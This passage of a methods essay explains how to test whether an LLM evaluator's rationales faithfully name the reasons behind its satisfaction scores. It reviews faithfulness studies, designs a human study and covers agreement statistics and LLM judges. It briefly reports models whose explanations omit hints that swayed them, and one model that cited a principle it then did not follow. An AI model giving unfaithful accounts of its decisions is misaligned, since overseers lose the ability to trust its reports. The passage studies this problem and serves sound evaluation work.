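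The other experiment is stronger. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint but that never mentioned it, and combined it with the original question without the hint. For an answer's probability *p*, question *x*, ordinary reasoning *c* and reasoning written under the hint *c*ₕ, they measured

E[*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)].

With the professor's hint, the probability of the hinted answer changed significantly for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the reasoning, so the reasoning was more than a justification written afterwards. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove reasoning unfaithful, not that all such reasoning is faithful.

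This defence works only for an evaluator that reasons before it scores, because a rationale written after the score can't have influenced it. Such a rationale might still describe the cause correctly, or give one true cause among several. But a rationale that omits length won't help an engineer find out why short answers get low scores, whether it is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) discusses a response that notes a professor's suggested answer and then claims to have reached the same answer independently. A keyword search counts the response as faithful because it mentions the professor, but a stricter LLM judge doesn't, because the response never gives the suggestion as a reason. Overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between methods,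 and by 43.4 points for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with someone. A figure for how often an evaluator admits to an influence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how admissions were counted.

### Using an explanation to predict the next score

Mentions are not the only way to judge an explanation. If a rationale describes how an evaluator scores, reading it should help someone predict the evaluator's score for a slightly different response. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

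NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For a satisfaction evaluator, the predictors would see the Lyon plan and its score, with or without the rationale, and then predict the score for one of the repaired plans. If they were right 60% of the time without the rationale and 70% with it, NSG would be 0.10/0.40 = 25%. This extends the repair test to any change in the response, including changes to things the rationale doesn't cover.

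Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with an NSG of 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that the models had some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacked, and it is evidence against the view that such explanations are only plausible stories. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening to explain its choice in a moral dilemma, then intervened when the victims' genders were swapped. The study used short descriptions with a few clear features, and satisfaction with a long conversation may be harder to explain.

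Another option is to build an explanation from the evaluator's behaviour instead of asking the evaluator for one. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to propose reasons for and against a verdict. It then uses LIME, an established technique, to estimate which words influenced the verdict, and keeps only the reasons that those words support. When a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, the explanation gave cutting as the reason for the flag and cooking as the reason against it. The method suits harmful content, which contains words that can trigger a verdict. It suits "insufficient detail" much less well, because it can't attribute a verdict to missing information, such as train times.

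Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to assess, and measuring whether people make better decisions with it than without it. They call this "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it".

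## Running a human study of the explanations

Matching models and repair tests can narrow down what is wrong with an evaluator's explanations, but only the person who complained can confirm that a rationale names their main reason. To settle this, a study needs both the original users and outside annotators who check the rationale against the response.

The protocol below continues the earlier invented example with ten times as many turns. Users disliked 3,200 turns and gave a reason for each. The evaluator labelled 1,200 of these "satisfied" and gave a reason for the other 2,000, choosing "detail" for 1,380.

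### Choosing the turns

A random sample of 200 from the 2,000 turns would contain about 138 labelled "detail". Only about 16 would be turns where the evaluator chose another label and the user gave a different reason. To learn about every kind of case, the team should group the turns by stated reason and label together, and draw the same number from each group. Three reasons and three labels give nine combinations, which the team can merge into four groups:

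| Group | Turns | Share | Chance of selection for a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and evaluator both chose "detail" | 720 | 36% | 14% |
| Evaluator chose "detail", user chose another reason | 660 | 33% | 15% |
| Both chose the same other reason | 460 | 23% | 22% |
| Evaluator chose another label, user chose a different reason | 160 | 8% | 63% |

When combining the results, the team has to weight each group by its share of the 2,000 turns. A plain average can mislead when the quality of explanations differs between groups, as it did in a study of recommendations. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model use a user's history to judge whether a recommended video or jacket suited that user, and explain each verdict in one sentence. Three human evaluators then read 100 explanations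 of matches and 100 of mismatches for each kind of product. For videos, they found that the history supported 88.3% of the explanations of matches but only 75.3% of the explanations of mismatches.

The paper's overall figure of 81.8% is the simple average of these two. But the model had instructions to reject an item unless the evidence was undeniable, so mismatches were probably more common than matches. If mismatches made up 90% of verdicts, the weighted average would be 76.6%.

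The study should also include about 100 of the 1,200 turns that the evaluator wrongly labelled "satisfied". The evaluator writes a rationale for these too, and it may mention the user's complaint as a minor flaw. Without them, the study would miss the cases where the evaluator detected no dissatisfaction.

The team needs to sample turns as they arrive, because users would forget the conversations by the time all 3,200 turns were collected. It can run the evaluator as soon as a user submits a reason, see which group the turn belongs to, and decide at random whether to show the rationale. A small pilot can estimate the group sizes needed to set the probabilities in the table. Some users will close the form when the extra questions appear, so the team should record how many do in each group.

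### Asking separate questions

Asking people whether an explanation is good would be quicker, but the answers would be hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) investigated what attributes underlie such overall preferences. They took pairs of step-by-step answers, mostly to maths and logic questions, for which people had already chosen the better one. Three language models scored the answers on 12 attributes, such as correctness, repetition and hallucination, and three of the researchers scored a sample. The researchers then trained a model to predict people's choices from these scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

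This produced eight rankings, one for each combination of the four sets of scores and two collections of questions. Correctness was among the top five attributes in all eight, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and hallucination in none. The researchers defined plausibility as seeming believable "regardless of truth", so a general preference for a rationale may partly reflect that it sounds right.

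The exact rankings deserve little weight. One collection had only 80 questions, and in the researchers' own scores for it, consistency with the problem statement counted against an answer, which looks like noise. The researchers also don't report how well the three human scorers agreed. The answers were solutions to problems rather than explanations of a score, but the risk of rewarding plausibility seems at least as great for explanations.

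An older study, *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023), is a better model for the questions. It collected explanations, some by people and some by language models, of how the writers of Reddit posts about COVID-19 saw their situations, for instance whom they held responsible. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification round assessed each explanation without knowing its source. They separately judged whether it was true to the post, whether it addressed the question, whether it justified the rating it came with, and whether it was useful.

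On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations by Alpaca-7B, a small model, averaged 0.82 for both relevance and justification but only 0.55 for being true to the post. A single quality score would have hidden this difference. The crowd workers could check an explanation against the post, but not against what the writer had felt. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their data records readers' perceptions, not the writers' views.

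A satisfaction study can avoid this limit by dividing the questions between two groups:

| Who answers | What they see | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user | The conversation | What was wrong with this response for you, and what mattered most? | Free text, then categories |
| Original user | Their own answer and the rationale | Is the problem named in the explanation one of your reasons? | Main reason, lesser reason, not a reason |
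| Original user | The same | Does the explanation rely on a wish that doesn't apply to this request? | Yes (which?), no |
| Three outside annotators | The conversation and the rationale | Is the named flaw in the response? | Yes, no, can't tell |
| Three outside annotators | The same | Does the explanation mention a requirement that isn't in the conversation? | Yes (quote it), no |

The user must answer the first question before seeing the rationale, and the form must then lock the answer. Suppose the Lyon traveller reads "The plan lacks timetables" first. They may only then notice that the timetables are missing, agree that this is a serious flaw, and give it as their reason. The study would then record a match that the rationale had created. The form can end by asking whether the user would now give a different main reason. The team should report how many say yes, but use the original answers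 for the main result.

Two questions deal with requirements from elsewhere because neither annotators nor users can detect them all. Annotators can see that an explanation of a gift recommendation mentions language practice and that the conversation doesn't. Unlike the user, they can't tell whether the requirement is irrelevant or reflects a relevant preference that the evaluator learned from an earlier chat. Annotators also need any background the user had, such as the task descriptions that Wang and colleagues gave their participants, or they will flag legitimate requirements.

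Many rationales list several flaws. For these, the form should ask about each flaw in turn, and the team should decide beforehand whether a match on any flaw counts or only a match on the first, which is stricter.

None of the raters should see the evaluator's score or label, and the annotators shouldn't see the user's reason. If the annotators knew the user had complained about the budget, they might be less willing to accept missing timetables as a flaw.

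Dividing the questions also makes it harder for people to answer all of them from one general impression. Que and colleagues asked the same three people whether each explanation was coherent, whether the user's history supported it, and whether it was persuasive. In all four groups of explanations, the share rated as supported was within three percentage points of the share rated as persuasive. The raters may have been persuaded only by supported explanations, or they may have formed one opinion and used it to answer both questions. No users said whether the explanations described their tastes, so the results don't show whether the persuasive explanations were right about them.

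### Sample size, agreement and a pass mark

For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error with *n* independent turns is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 7 percentage points for 200 turns and 5 for 400. For a group of 100 turns, the margin is about 10 points, which is small enough to tell a group with many matches from one with few, but too large to compare groups with similar match rates.

Several turns from one user provide less information than the same number from different users, because a person who wants detail once will probably want it again. If each user contributes *m* turns and the correlation between answers from the same user is *ρ*, the effective number of turns is

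*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If each user contributes four turns and the correlation between turns from the same user is 0.2, 400 turns give only as much precision as 250 independent turns, and the margin of error rises from 5 to 6 percentage points. Using one turn per user is simplest. If that isn't possible, the team should calculate its confidence intervals by resampling whole users instead of single turns.

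The three annotators should all rate the same rationales, and the team should report both the percentage on which they all agree and a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa is one such measure and extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some ratings are missing or the answers have an order. Zhan and colleagues reported alphas between 0.58 and 0.72 for their four questions. A pilot of about 30 rationales will usually show which instructions the annotators interpret differently, so they can discuss those before the main study. Once the main study starts, they shouldn't discuss individual cases, because their judgments would no longer be independent.

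Only the user can say what their main reason was, so researchers can't calculate agreement between raters for that question. The nearest equivalent is how often users give the same reason when asked again, which also limits the match rate the evaluator can reach.

Generic rationales can inflate the match rate in a human study, just as they can with a matching model, so the study needs the same control. Some users should see a rationale that the evaluator wrote for someone else's response. Automatic measures don't always distinguish real rationales from swapped ones. When Zhan and colleagues measured word overlap between rationales, pairs written about different posts scored slightly higher than pairs written by two annotators about the same post.

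The swapped rationale should come from a similar task, because a traveller to Lyon will reject a comment about hotels in Porto simply because it names the wrong city. Swapping rationales that have the same label is a harder test that shows whether the text adds anything to the label. The team must remove personal details before showing anyone a rationale from another person's conversation, especially if the evaluator uses a memory of its users. Afterwards, the team should also tell participants that some of the explanations were not about their own conversation.

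The team should write down its pass marks before seeing any results, because almost any figure can seem acceptable in hindsight. For instance, it might require the whole 95% interval to lie above 70% for naming the user's main reason and above 85% for groundedness. It should also set a minimum difference between real and swapped rationales, perhaps 30 points.

These numbers are a matter of judgment and depend on how the team will use the explanations. A pass mark also affects the sample size. An evaluator that really names the main reason 75% of the time needs nearly 600 independent turns to have an 80% chance of clearing a 70% mark in this way.

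### Letting an LLM rate groundedness

Outside annotators are the easiest people to replace with a model, because they judge only what is in the text. The best recent evidence on whether this works concerns rationales about images. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether a picture will persuade people of a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and explain why. Three of the researchers judged whether the picture supported each rationale in a sample. All three gave the same judgment on 88.9% of the rationales, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68.

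Their first automatic judge, GPT-5 with a simple prompt, agreed poorly with the majority judgment of the three people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.145). For example, it accepted a rationale that mentioned security personnel when the picture only showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. The researchers wrote more precise guidelines, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra, which raised kappa to 0.418. They changed all three at once, so it isn't clear how much the better model contributed.

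They then tested the new judge on 300 more rationales:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra accepted | 238 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra rejected | 33 | 20 |

In 33 of the 42 disagreements, the model rejected a rationale that people had accepted. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model is conservative and suitable for screening, since people also accepted 96.4% of the rationales it accepted.

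This conclusion is too generous. People accepted 271 of the 300 rationales, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 90.3% of the time. The model also had far more chances to reject a good rationale than to accept a bad one. It rejected 12% of the rationales that people accepted but accepted 31% of those that people rejected, so a team using it to find fabricated flaws would miss almost a third of them.

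The model is still useful because it is cheap. The researchers put its cost at about $0.017 per rationale, compared with $0.60 for three people who each spend one minute at $12 an hour. The human figure is an estimate that excludes recruitment and training. At these prices, having people rate all 300 rationales would cost $180. Having the model rate them all and people check only the 53 it rejected would cost about $37. This would correct the 33 wrong rejections but leave the nine wrong acceptances, so the team would report 6.7% of rationales as ungrounded instead of the true 9.7%. For another $60, people could check a random 100 of the accepted rationales to estimate how many ungrounded ones remained.

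### The alternative annotator test

A kappa of 0.418 isn't enough to decide whether a model is good enough to replace people, because people also disagree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, which a groundedness study will already have.

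Suppose three annotators and a model have each rated 100 rationales. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each rationale, compare the model's answer and that annotator's answer with the answers of the other two.
2. Count how often the model agrees with the others at least as well as the annotator does, and how often the annotator agrees at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. Suppose the model's share is 0.88 and the annotator's is 0.92.
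3. Choose an allowance, *ε*, for the fact that the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. Test whether the annotator's lead, 0.04 in this case, is reliably smaller than *ε*. If it is, the model wins against that annotator.
5. Repeat this for the other annotators, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, which means two out of three.

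In the example, the lead has a standard error of about 0.045. With an allowance of 0.15, the test statistic is (0.04 − 0.15)/0.045, or about −2.5, and the *p*-value is about 0.008, so the model wins. With an allowance of 0.1, the *p*-value is about 0.09 and the model loses. The result can therefore depend on the allowance, and a model can pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces. The team should choose the allowance in advance, like the other pass marks.

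Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten tasks, and the results varied widely. With a simple prompt, there were two tasks that no model passed. In a set of ten questions about emotional support for young people, every model passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four other questions, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably pass more often. The variation is still a good reason to test a model separately on each question, because a model that can replace people at spotting missing timetables may still miss an irrelevant requirement.

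Groundedness ratings are a problem when nearly all rationales are grounded. In one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, 89% of items had the top mark for consistency, and they note that a model giving every item the top mark would pass. They suggest weighting the items so that each possible answer counts equally, which makes the test fairer but less precise. If only 10 of 100 rationales are ungrounded, the weighted test is about as precise as a test with 36 items. A team can add more ungrounded rationales from the swapped control, though these may be easier to spot than flaws that the evaluator invented for the response it was judging.

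The test can't show that a model has identified a user's private reason. Calderon and colleagues prove that when answers are categories, a judge gets the best possible result on their measure by always predicting the annotators' majority vote. This is reasonable for groundedness, because everyone can check the same text. But suppose three annotators all guess that the Lyon traveller was dissatisfied because of the missing timetables, when the real reason was the budget. A model that makes the same wrong guess would get a perfect result and score far above one that correctly names the budget. Chu and colleagues found with search conversations that annotators can easily agree with one another and still be wrong about users.

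Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for cases where only one expert is available. It compares how well a model and less qualified annotators match the expert. A team could treat each user as the expert on their own turn and test whether a model guesses users' reasons at least as well as outsiders do. This comparison would be useful, but it still requires the users' answers. Passing would also mean little, because outsiders often guess poorly and a model could beat them while still being wrong about most users.

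### A worked set of results

In the invented study, the team collects ratings for 100 turns from each of the four groups and 100 turns that the evaluator labelled "satisfied". Another 200 users, drawn at random from those whose turns received a reason label, see a swapped rationale. Each user contributes one turn. If a rationale names several flaws, the team counts only the first.

| Group | Share of labelled turns | Flaw is in the response | Main reason | Lesser reason | Not a reason | Requirement from elsewhere |
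|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose "detail" | 36% | 94% | 78% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| Evaluator "detail", user another reason | 33% | 90% | 18% | 47% | 35% | 9% |
| Both chose the same other reason | 23% | 88% | 82% | 10% | 8% | 14% |
| Evaluator another label, user a different reason | 8% | 71% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 22% |
| **Weighted total** | 100% | 89% | 55% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Swapped rationales | – | 61% | 24% | 27% | 49% | 38% |
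| Labelled "satisfied" | – | – | 6% | 8% | 86% | – |

The main result is the weighted total, in which the rationale includes the user's main reason on 55% of the turns with a reason label, with a margin of error of 4 points. The plain average of the four groups would have been 50%, because it gives the smallest group as much weight as the largest. Swapped rationales include the main reason for 24% of users, which is 31 points lower than for the real ones, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The real rationales clearly contain information about the individual user, though the difference is only just above the 30-point minimum the team had set.

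Groundedness is 89% ± 3 points, so the whole interval is above the 85% pass mark. The interval for the main reason is far below its 70% pass mark. The team can therefore use the rationales to find flaws worth fixing, but shouldn't report them as users' complaints.

In the second group, where the evaluator overused "detail", its rationales usually describe a real flaw. That flaw was a lesser complaint for 47% of users, which suggests that the evaluator ranks complaints wrongly. For another 35%, it wasn't a reason for their dissatisfaction.

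The label and the rationale can also succeed on different turns. The labels match users' reasons on 59% of turns and the rationales on 55%, but both match on only 47%. The rationale misses the user's main reason on 22% of the turns where the label matches, and names it on 18% of the turns where the label doesn't. Comparing only the labels would count the first set of turns as successes and the second as failures.

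In the third group, the label is always right, but 14% of the rationales include requirements from elsewhere, as in the anniversary gift case. The team should read these rationales alongside the user memory to see where the requirements came from.

Across all 3,200 disliked turns, including those the evaluator labelled "satisfied", the rationale includes the user's main reason only 36% of the time (last row). More than half of the failures are turns where the evaluator didn't recognise that the user was dissatisfied, so the team would gain more from improving the scores than from rewriting the instructions for the rationale.
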